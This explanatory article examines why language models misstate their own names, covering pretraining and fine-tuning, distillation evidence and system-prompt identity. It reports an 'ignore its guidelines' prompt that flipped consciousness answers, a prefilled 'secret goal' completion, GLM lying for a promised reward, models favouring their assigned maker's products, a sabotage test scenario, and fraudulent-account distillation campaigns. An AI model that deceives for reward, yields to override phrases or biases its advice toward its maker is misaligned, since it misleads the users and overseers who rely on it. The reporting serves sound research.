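| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person AI statements with the template | Not tested | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| First-person AI statements without it | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
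| Ratio with the template | Not tested | 2.34 | 2.42 | 1.95 |
| Ratio without it | 0.058 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The rise from 1.8% to 31.1% therefore combines the effects of SFT and the template. On plain text, without the template, SFT raised the rate only to 7.1%. Some of the drop from 31.1% to 7.1% may have occurred because plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained on chats.

Even with the template, the finished assistant didn't always write as an AI. When Šekrst asked it for a diary entry "as yourself", 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. When the prompt asked for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries had AI content, so the model was able to write such a diary.

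Šekrst interprets this to mean that post-training teaches a response to certain kinds of question rather than a stable account of what the model is. Results from another pair of prompts support this interpretation. The finished assistant said no in 23 of 25 answers when asked directly whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

The same distinction would apply to product names. Suppose Northmoor's corpus contained thousands of conversations with Osprey 4. The base version of Tansy 3 could probably write a convincing scene in which Osprey introduces itself, but it wouldn't necessarily answer a direct question as Osprey. Once post-training had taught it to speak as an assistant, though, "Osprey" would be one of the names it could use for that assistant. So both the corpus and the post-training may be needed to produce a wrong name in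 a finished product.

### How far the result extends

None of the forty prompts asked a model for its name or maker. A model might learn its name differently from how it learns the phrase "As an AI language model", because assistants from many companies use that phrase, while a name belongs to one company's assistant.

The models were also very small. Šekrst cites evidence from larger collections, including a 2026 study in which Plisiecki and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 206 open models. They concluded that post-training adds an assistant character and separately suppresses claims about inner experience. But they used finished base models, not checkpoints from a single training run, so their data can't show when a behaviour first appears.

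The comparison between Pythia and OLMo 2 doesn't isolate the effect of dates either. The OLMo 2 model has more than twice as many parameters, and the two corpora differ in more than their age. The phrase count for OLMo 2's pretraining data is also approximate, because Šekrst counted the phrases in Dolma version 1.7, a stand-in for the mixture OLMo 2 trained on. Even a tenfold error, though, would leave a large gap between the two counts, 0.28 and 2,664.

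A larger uncertainty is that OLMo 2's corpus ended only about a year after the release of ChatGPT. Given the rise in ChatGPT phrases that the FineWeb team found, a corpus from 2026 may contain far more assistant text than Dolma. Even if "As an AI language model" had become a hundred times as common in the corpus, it would still appear 95 times as often per token in the SFT examples. Ordinary web text is therefore unlikely to match the effect of SFT, but a base model from 2026 might well speak as an assistant more often than OLMo 2 did.

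Developers can also add a separate training phase between pretraining and post-training. Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic has used such a phase to train models on stories of AIs behaving admirably. A recent model that behaved like an assistant before SFT might have learned to do so from such documents.

### What the Assistant resembles in a base model

A study of much larger models looked inside them instead of counting what they wrote. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They had three finished assistants answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations when each model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

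$$v=\bar{a}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

Here ā is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and r<sub>k</sub> is the average activation for role k, one of the K roles it fully played. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for the Assistant and (1, 1) for the roles, the axis would be (2, 0).

The researchers could then steer a model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it generated text. A positive multiple pushes the model toward the Assistant, and a negative one pushes it toward other characters. In the two-number example, steering would change only the first number.

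Lu and colleagues tested what this axis represents before post-training by extracting it from the post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength.

Steering toward the Assistant made the base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. They also used more words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining corpus, and that post-training adds other associations, including being an AI.

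This fits Šekrst's result and extends it to models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1's data ran to December 2023, so it presumably included plenty of text about ChatGPT. Some of the answers used to calculate the axis even came from models whose system prompt had told them they were large language models. Yet in the base models, the same direction brought out mainly human characters. The openings probably contributed, since text on the web that begins "My job is to" is nearly always written by a person describing their own work. Openings that suited a program equally well would have been a fairer test of whether the base models associated the Assistant with AI.

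Steering finished models away from the Assistant had a more direct effect on the names they gave. In one example, Qwen 3 32B was given a system prompt to act as a debugger. When asked its name, it still answered Qwen, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. After some steering, it answered Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B gave human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma mostly gave non-human ones.

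Qwen's official name was still in its weights, since the unsteered model gave it. The name seems to belong to the Assistant character, so a model that moves away from this character can also stop giving the name. This would also explain why Šekrst's models stopped describing themselves as AIs when they had no template to mark the assistant's turn.

### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

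These results fit the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, which holds that post-training selects and refines one of a base model's many characters. Marks and colleagues cite the Assistant Axis as evidence, but the two papers aren't fully independent because Jack Lindsey co-wrote both.

According to all three accounts, a model learns characters in pretraining, and post-training makes one of them the default. None of them implies that newer web text alone would make the assistant the default. A prompt can have some of the same effect as post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new request, and a base model continued in the same style. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so a model doesn't need to have learned about it to play an assistant.

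The two accounts may differ on where the Assistant gets traits that nobody specified. Lu and colleagues trace the Assistant mainly to helpful people. Marks and colleagues agree that people are an important source, and note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. But they also expect the Assistant to take traits from the AIs that appear in the pretraining data.

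In the most striking example from Marks and colleagues, a tester started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about the dangers of AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would encourage this goal. The answer is evidence that text about AIs can fill a gap in a finished assistant's description of itself. It isn't evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the opening all but required the model to name one.

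An experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse, even after post-training, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. If the same applies to names, more text about Claude in the pretraining data would make an assistant more likely to call itself Claude when its developer had not taught it a name.

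Šekrst's results don't contradict this, because the phrases in that study appeared thousands of times in the SFT examples. The results show how strongly fine-tuning can determine answers it covers, but provide little evidence about answers it leaves out. The persona selection model is therefore most useful for language models whose developers did not teach them a name.

It can explain a model's mention of "our ancestors" by the people in the corpus and its mention of paperclips by the AIs there, but it is less useful for predicting which character such a model will draw on. Marks and colleagues also urge caution about the evidence from inside models, because researchers may find the features that a model keeps from pretraining easier to interpret than those it learns later. That would make the Assistant look more like an inherited character than it is.

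The characters a model plays may also be tied to a particular period. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after fine-tuning on old-fashioned names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Their explanation is that someone who uses such names probably lived then, so the training made the Assistant more like a person from that period. A small set of examples changed which part of the pretraining corpus the model drew on, although the corpus itself stayed the same.

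### Models that learned only from old text

Some researchers have trained models on corpora that end decades before the first chatbot. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Other projects have trained models on Victorian books, on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and on corpora with a series of end dates between 1913 and 1946.

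A pretraining corpus that ends in 1913 may contain stories about mechanical men, but no AI assistants. At that time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. If a model must base its Assistant character on characters in its corpus, models trained on this one should describe themselves as people.

Asking modern models to write as people from the past doesn't create the same conditions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that the models added disclaimers in up to 20% of cases, depending on the model, such as saying they were not familiar with something "as of 1914". A writer in 1914 would have had no reason to qualify their knowledge that way.

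Historical models need post-training to hold a conversation, but most ready-made examples come from modern assistants or from people who know what an assistant should sound like. To keep those expectations out of talkie, Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during preference training, and finished with another round of supervised fine-tuning on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gives talkie some modern habits. A smaller version wrote its answers as lists after this training.

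Luo and colleagues were stricter about their SFT examples, in which the answers could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude helped write some of the questions, but the answers could hardly contain a phrase like "As an AI language model". TypewriterLM is therefore unusually good for testing what an assistant says about itself when neither its corpus nor its example answers describe an AI.

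Even these corpora contain some later text. The 13-billion-parameter talkie has a little knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library catalogue that dated journals by their first volume. They found that TypewriterLM and talkie showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the later events tested. This is only limited evidence that little later text got in, because TypewriterLM could correctly explain and date just 6% of the events from before its cutoff.

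There doesn't seem to be a systematic test of how historical models describe themselves. Talkie and its "modern twin" would suit one, since Levine and colleagues gave the twin the same architecture but trained it on recent web text from FineWeb. Researchers could fine-tune both base models on the same old manuals, with no mention of AI, and ask each who it is. If the persona selection model is right, the modern twin would probably be more likely to call itself an AI. If both described themselves as people, newer pretraining text would not have been enough to produce an AI assistant, even with conversational fine-tuning.

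The only evidence so far is a single answer. In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, a user's post, talkie describes itself as an unmarried man of Scottish and English descent, born in Virginia in 1856, who attended Princeton, studied law without practising it, and wrote several books. The user asked for a description in human terms, so the answer doesn't show what talkie would say if asked what it was.

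When talkie had to invent a gentleman of the period, it may well have borrowed from Woodrow Wilson, the American president from 1913 to 1921. Wilson was born in the same year and state as the character, and he too went to Princeton, studied law and wrote books. American text from before 1931 must contain a great deal about him. But talkie was not simply repeating his biography, since Wilson also practised law for a short time and married twice.

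## Does a wrong name show that a model was trained on a rival's output?

If both the corpus and the post-training can contribute to a wrong name, the name alone is weak evidence of how a developer trained the model. Still, when Li and colleagues, who published the 2024 count of wrong names, asked 208 users why models misidentify themselves, 30% answered that the model may have plagiarized another. Slightly more users each blamed incorrect information in the training data (36%) and errors in the model's design or operation (34%).

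Plagiarism in this setting usually means distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Developers often distill their own models legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who train on a competitor's output without permission.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation for a wrong name is deliberate distillation. A developer can send a competitor's assistant millions of questions and use the answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some answers will contain the competitor's name in the assistant's turn. This would explain why a model gives that particular name rather than another one found on the web.

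A developer that never used a competitor's model could still train on its answers, because people post conversations with assistants online. Chatbot text also seems to have become more common in web crawls since 2023. A corpus collected from these pages will contain many replies in which an assistant gives its name.

A model can infer a wrong name without training on transcripts of a rival's output. If post-training teaches a model that it is an AI assistant but doesn't teach it its name well, the model may give the name of whichever assistant best fits the conversation. News articles about ChatGPT could be enough to make ChatGPT the best guess. The persona selection model would also predict this.

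| Evidence | Deliberate distillation | Transcripts from the web | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Nearly always the same wrong name | Several names, led by the most common in the corpus | Changes with the wording and the context |
| Language | Strongest in the languages of the copied answers | Follows the conversations people post in each language | Switches to an assistant that suits the language |
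| Base and finished versions | Stronger in the finished version, if the answers entered in post-training | Already present in the base version | Appears when post-training teaches the role but not the name |
| Writing style | Resembles one competitor | Resembles assistants in general | Needs no resemblance, although one could prompt the name |
| Timing | Can change with each round of post-training | Changes gradually as newer text enters the corpus | Can disappear once the developer teaches the right name |

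Some of these predictions overlap. For example, Kimi's consistent use of the name Claude could fit either distillation or inference. An outdated version number doesn't help much in telling them apart. Claude Sonnet 4 has called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so another model could have learned the older name from Claude's own answers or from years of web text about Claude.

### A test that can't separate copying from web text

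Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure how much models had learned from one another. Their identity test starts with 50 prompts about topics such as a model's developers, technology and location. An automated tool repeatedly rewrites the prompts to get past the answers that developers trained the model to give. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then checks each reply against the official facts.

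The test produces three scores. The loose score counts any contradiction of the facts, the strict score counts only replies in which the model claims to be another known model, and the hard score counts only replies that mention an identity the prompt did not. DeepSeek V3 had a strict score of 0.25 but a hard score of 0.07, so the prompts may have suggested many of the wrong names. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts involved role-play that could cause such errors.

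Of the eight models in the main test, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3 gave the largest numbers of suspicious replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. For Qwen-Max, 32% of the replies that counted toward the strict score were related to Claude. One described the model as created by Anthropic "to be helpful, harmless, and honest", which is very close to Claude's own wording in the same test.

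A separate test compared models' answers with GPT-4o's. A judging model scored each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity in style, logic and content. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest average, 3.63, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74. DeepSeek V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o.

To check this measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. On one set of questions, its similarity score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. So training on another model's answers makes a model more similar to it, at least on the questions used in training. But two developers who train on much of the same web text and reward the same kinds of answer could also produce similar assistants without copying each other.

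The most informative result is a comparison of base models with their finished versions. These are the strict identity scores:

| Model | Base version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than finished models. Text from the web explains this result better than deliberate distillation does, because developers usually train on a competitor's answers during post-training, which should make the finished model more likely to give the competitor's name. They also say that base models probably absorb other models' outputs from public internet data. A developer could add copied answers to the pretraining corpus, so the table doesn't rule out deliberate distillation, but it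 does show that the score doesn't distinguish deliberate distillation from exposure to web text.

The two tests also give conflicting results for Llama. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had the highest identity score in the table, but the finished version was the least similar to GPT-4o. If both tests measured distillation well, their results would probably agree more closely, although post-training could explain some of the difference.

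Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it scored lower on the identity test than GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3. Most of its replies named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, as its developer. The researchers suspect that Microsoft had carefully prepared the training data about identity. A developer can therefore rely heavily on another model's output without producing a model that gives the wrong name.

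### Comparing how models write

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the outputs of models that gave wrong names with those of the models they named. They gave the models the same questions and counted how often each answer used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then calculated the distance between the resulting lists of frequencies, p and q:

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2}$$

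For example, if one model used 30% nouns and 20% verbs and another used 26% and 23%, the distance over those two categories would be 5 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-2 were very close, with a distance of 0.9. Models that gave wrong names had clearly different outputs from the models they named. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, or false statements made up by the model, and did not come from copying.

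The comparison is good evidence that Northmoor didn't just release Osprey 4 under its own name, because the word frequencies of the two products would then be nearly identical. But if Northmoor had fine-tuned its own base model on some of Osprey's answers, Tansy 3 could still write differently because of its other training. The study also assumed that developers acted in good faith, so it wasn't designed to look for deliberate distillation.

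The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked similar on one set of questions but could differ considerably on another. Even if the researchers are right about hallucination, that doesn't explain why a model makes up one name more often than another.

### Learning a name from answers that don't contain it

A reader commenting on *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* pointed out that a developer could just replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the data, which seems like an easy way to hide distillation. The reader therefore suspected that something stranger than copying was behind Kimi's answers.

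*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows why replacing the name might not work. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several assistants, removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. As a control, they used answers written by people. They then asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

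The base version of OLMo 3 32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. After fine-tuning on human answers, the rates were 45.5% for GPT and 2.8% for Claude. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate for GPT to 70.5%, and fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the rate for Claude to 52.8%, although none of the examples contained either name.

The result with human answers is the best evidence that a model can infer a wrong name rather than copy it from a rival's output. A developer could train this base model without any other assistant's answers and still get a model that called itself GPT almost half the time. The GPT answers rose partly because the model named an assistant more often, in 62.5% of answers instead of 50.0%. But GPT's share of those names also grew, from 51% to 73%.

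These figures can give a rough idea of how strongly a wrong name suggests distillation. To update the odds that a developer trained on a competitor's answers, one multiplies them by a ratio:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{trained on the competitor's answers})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{trained on human answers})}$$

For OLMo 3 32B, R is about 1.5 for GPT (70.5 divided by 45.5) and about 19 for Claude (52.8 divided by 2.8). Suppose an investigator thought there was a 20% chance that a developer had trained this model on a competitor's answers. That estimate would rise only to about 28% if the model called itself GPT, but to just over 80% if it called itself Claude.

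The figure for Claude is probably much too high for a commercial assistant. The calculation compares training only on Claude's answers with training only on human ones, but real developers use a mixture, which may include chatbot text that other people posted or published as datasets. Developers also usually teach their models a name. As text about Claude accumulates, more models may call themselves Claude without any distillation. The difference between the two ratios is still informative. A model that calls itself ChatGPT, as DeepSeek V3 did, provides very little evidence that its developer copied OpenAI's answers.

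The dates of the corpora seem to matter here too. After training on GPT-4o's answers, eight of nine base models called themselves GPT significantly more often. The exception was Pythia, which learned from text collected before ChatGPT. Training on Claude's answers had a corresponding effect only in models with later corpora. OLMo 3's corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, and fine-tuning the model on DeepSeek V3's answers had little effect on the name it gave. The newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of dates.

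The researchers think models learn from the corpus how Claude writes and that the writer of such text calls itself Claude. They found a posted conversation in Dolma in which Claude describes its training with the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", the same phrase Qwen-Max used. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older, better-known versions from the right family. One Qwen3.5 model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name it must have learned in earlier training.

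To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in broken English, such as "Me talk place names by country", without any formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models they tested. DeepSeek V3.1 still showed a 28-point rise, down from 66, so the content of the answers probably mattered too.

The effect was much less consistent in models that had already gone through post-training. The largest Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on Sonnet 4's answers and in 4.0% after training on human ones, but Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. The researchers are unsure whether such differences could help detect distillation, because a model that keeps its own name may have had stronger training about that name. They ran each version of the experiment only once.

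### Access records and Anthropic's accusation

A company that suspects distillation can examine who used its service, which may be much better evidence than the name a model gives itself. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

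Anthropic said it based the accusation on internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not rely on what the accused companies' models call themselves. The metadata from Moonshot's requests reportedly matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

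If these details are accurate, they are hard to explain by web text or inference. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the statement to argue for export controls on chips. The statement describes the access records without including them, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Such records would also show only what a company requested, not which answers it used for training.

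The accusation fits some wrong names better than others. Moonshot's Kimi models tend to call themselves Claude, but Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's exchanges, so those exchanges can't be matched to a particular version of Kimi. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly calls itself ChatGPT, which exchanges with Claude wouldn't explain.

Many of the exchanges may never have contained Claude's name. Anthropic said the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. An assistant has little reason to give its name during these tasks. Training on the exchanges might still have transferred the name through Claude's style, as in the fine-tuning experiment, but a set of grades probably contains much less of that style than an ordinary conversation.

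Anthropic later made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. TweakTown reports that Anthropic's letter to two US senators, dated 10 June 2026, alleged 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In Ryan Greenblatt's tests of Kimi K3, a Qwen model never called itself Claude in 48 answers. That result doesn't necessarily contradict the accusation, because Alibaba may have trained that model before the alleged exchanges.

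A wrong name shouldn't be enough to accuse a developer of distillation. If it proved distillation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's Chinese answers in *Some models don't identify with their official name* would prove that Anthropic had copied both OpenAI and DeepSeek. Chinese transcripts on the web or a guess based on the language would explain these answers more simply.

Kimi's answers are harder to explain by the language of the conversation, because Kimi also calls itself Claude in English. An assistant speaking English is at least as likely to be ChatGPT as Claude, and the web contains far more text about ChatGPT. Distillation is therefore a more plausible explanation for Kimi's wrong name than for Claude's, although training Kimi not to call itself ChatGPT could have had the same effect.

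### What changes when a model is told it is Claude

Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim looked for traces of Claude in behaviour as well as in names. In July 2026, they assigned each of seven models a different identity by adding one line to its system prompt. They reasoned that being told "You are Claude" should bring out Claude's behaviour in a model that had learned Claude as a character, but should not change the behaviour of a model that had learned only the name.

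GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 had reportedly called themselves Claude in conversations with users. But with an empty system prompt, GLM gave its own name in all ten runs, while Kimi called itself Claude in four of ten. Directly assigning Kimi the Claude identity had little effect, as it accepted that identity in five of ten runs.

GLM answered 17% of sensitive questions about China without censorship by default, and 85% when the prompt told it that it was Claude. But the name Claude wasn't necessary for a large increase. The rate was 62% to 81% when the prompt instead described GLM's developer as a Western company, and 27% when it described the developer as based in Beijing. Moonshot's filter rejected 40 of 48 requests to Kimi before they reached the model, so the test revealed little about what Kimi had learned.

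Berczi and Kim also tested whether the models would lie when a prompt promised a reward for it. In one scenario, a hiring manager asked whether the model had finished summarizing a document and said that only candidates who answered yes would get the job. The table includes the results of these tests and the share of responses that contained certain habits of style:

| Measure | GLM 5.2 | GLM told it is Claude | Kimi K3 | Kimi told it is Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
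|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 63–69% | 22% | 1% | 1% | Near zero |
| Phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% | 88% |
| "I appreciate" | 11% | 61% | 21% | 23% | 1% |
| Long dashes | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% | 0% |

GLM seems to deceive less often when the prompt makes it clear that it is working as an assistant, whatever its name. Every assistant identity the researchers tried, including GLM's own, reduced its deception rate to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt that contained only the date reduced it to 43%. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that GLM was trained on Claude's output.

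The writing style is better evidence that GLM has learned something specific about Claude. GLM used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" much more often when told it was Claude, while GPT-5.2 never used them in these scenarios. GLM also exaggerated the style, using "I appreciate" in 61% of its responses, compared with Sonnet's 1%. Berczi and Kim describe the result as a stereotype of Claude from the training data. It seems more like a mixture of text by and about Claude than a close copy of Sonnet 4.6, although earlier Claude models may have used "I appreciate" more often.

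Kimi called itself Claude but showed little of Claude's style. The fine-tuning experiment showed that a model that picks up Claude's style can start calling itself Claude, but that doesn't seem to explain Kimi's answer. Moonshot could still have trained Kimi on code and tool use generated by Claude, which wouldn't necessarily affect how Kimi responds to a request to lie. The style comparison also depends on a few phrases that the researchers chose by hand.

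When Greenblatt wrote the start of Kimi K3's answer, the model completed it with dated identifiers for Claude, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". According to Berczi and Kim, real Claude models never use these identifiers for themselves, so Kimi is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's descriptions of itself. It could have learned them from logs that record a model's identifier beside each answer, but programmers also put these identifiers in code, some of which is on the web.

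Greenblatt also found that most of the wrong names came from a single wording of the question. This fits inference or incomplete identity training better than it fits a name Kimi had learned thoroughly. Berczi and Kim say their naming results are "not proof of a distillation", but they believe the results show that the models' weights contain Claude's idea of itself. For GLM, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the model has learned to imitate how Claude supposedly talks.

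### Agents that said they were Claude

An investigation in October 2026 shows how a wrong name can mislead people trying to identify a model in use. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, a group called Swarmchasers tracked AI agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Agents are systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. The group traced the activity to Tencent's cloud service and exchanged messages with some of the agents, several of which said they were Claude.

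The group then compared 426 programs the agents wrote with programs that 12 known models wrote under similar restrictions. None of the agents' programs used capital letters in the declaration that opens an HTML document, whereas Claude models used them 79% to 97% of the time. About two-thirds of the agents' programs fit on one line, compared with 3% to 10% of Claude's.

This makes it less likely that Claude wrote the programs, but unknown instructions could have changed how the agents wrote code. The group did not claim to have identified the model. A source close to Tencent told the group that a team had been evaluating other companies' models, so more than one model may have been involved. Tencent had not officially answered the group's questions when the report came out.

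In a separate test without a system prompt, Tencent's Hy3 called itself Claude in 29 of 36 answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. Neither called itself Claude in 12 attempts in Chinese. Stronger identity training in Chinese would explain the difference, as it might for the Hy3 preview in ZenMux's data. But it would not explain where the name came from. Distillation, web transcripts and inference are all possible sources, and Chinese training examples could have suppressed the name in each case.

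The wrong name could also have come from the agents' instructions. Swarmchasers suggested that the software running the agents might have described them as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In that case, a model could have called itself Claude without having learned to do so in training. The group had also attracted the agents with a misleading offer of help, so the agents' replies did not come from a controlled test.

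Markers that a developer places in its own model's answers could provide better evidence. Suppose Osprey's maker used an unusual but harmless variable name only in the code it sent to a group of suspicious accounts. If Tansy 3 later used that variable name far more often than other models did, web text and inference would be poor explanations. The test would work even if Northmoor had taught Tansy 3 its correct name.

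## How do developers teach a model who it is?

Northmoor can teach Tansy 3 its name through a system prompt, fine-tuning examples, or documents added to the training corpus. A system prompt affects one conversation without changing the weights. Training on the examples or documents changes the weights, so the model can give its name even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Stating the name in the system prompt

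A system prompt can give a model facts from after its training ended. Northmoor's might read: "You are Tansy 3, made by Northmoor. Today is 14 September. Tansy 3 is our newest model, and Tansy 2 is still on sale." The date would help the model judge how old its knowledge is, and the last sentence would update what it knows about the product line. Northmoor could rewrite the prompt on the day it released Tansy 4.

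ChatGPT's prompt seems to start much the same way. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that GPT-4o, when asked for its instructions on the public website, produced a text beginning "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." It also reports similar openings in prompts obtained from other models. A model can misquote its instructions, so prompts that developers publish, such as Anthropic's sample prompt for Claude, are better evidence.

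Developers who build on a model through its API have to supply this line themselves. Without it, GPT-4o gave the confused answers mentioned earlier, such as calling itself Claude 2.0, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same. The questions were leading, but a model that had learned its own name well should have corrected them.

A name in the prompt doesn't always override the weights, as Berczi and Kim found when they told Kimi K3 that it was Claude.

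### What else changes with the name

The self-preference researchers also measured how an assigned name affects a model's judgements. They gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two product names beside each. A model with no preference would make the choice that favours its own product about half the time. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Condition | Choices favouring GPT over Gemini | Choices favouring GPT over Claude |
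|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| Programming interface, told it is ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Programming interface, told it is the competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

One line in the system prompt could create or reverse the preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash responded less consistently. It chose Gemini over Claude 90% of the time when told it was Gemini and 12% of the time when told it was Claude, but when told it was ChatGPT, it merely became roughly neutral between Gemini and GPT.

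The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers invented. No corpus could have contained praise for Kingo, so the preference can't have come from what people had written about it.

The name affected practical advice too. In one scenario, a hospital representative asked how safe a medical chatbot was, and the researchers varied which model powered it. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 on a seven-point scale and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across this and two other scenarios, about a job candidate and a security product, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point.

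The researchers argue that the models were not just playing a role, partly because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. This isn't conclusive, because a model could be playing ChatGPT as a character that considers itself neutral but still favours its own maker. Either way, renaming an assistant may change which products it recommends, apart from any effect of the corpus's dates.

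A name can also affect how much of its trained character a model shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The Anthropic researchers think that safety training had attached partly to the Claude character. If so, giving Claude a new name in a business's system prompt might weaken some of the effect of that training, although a fictional sabotage test is very different from ordinary use of a renamed product.

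The system prompt also matters during fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen models have a default system prompt that begins "You are Qwen". *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For Qwen2.5-32B, the problem largely disappeared when the researchers removed the default prompt from the fine-tuning examples. One possible reason is that the prompt made the examples evidence about Qwen's character and not just about how to do one task.

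### Example answers about identity

A developer who wants the name in the weights can write example answers for SFT. Suppose Northmoor pairs the question "Who made you?" with the answer "I am Tansy 3, made by Northmoor." Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question, and y<sub>t</sub> is token t of the answer, which has T tokens. If "Tansy" is one token and the model at first gives it a probability of 0.02 after "I am", that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the token adds only 0.05. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so the model would learn "I am Osprey" just as readily if that were the example.

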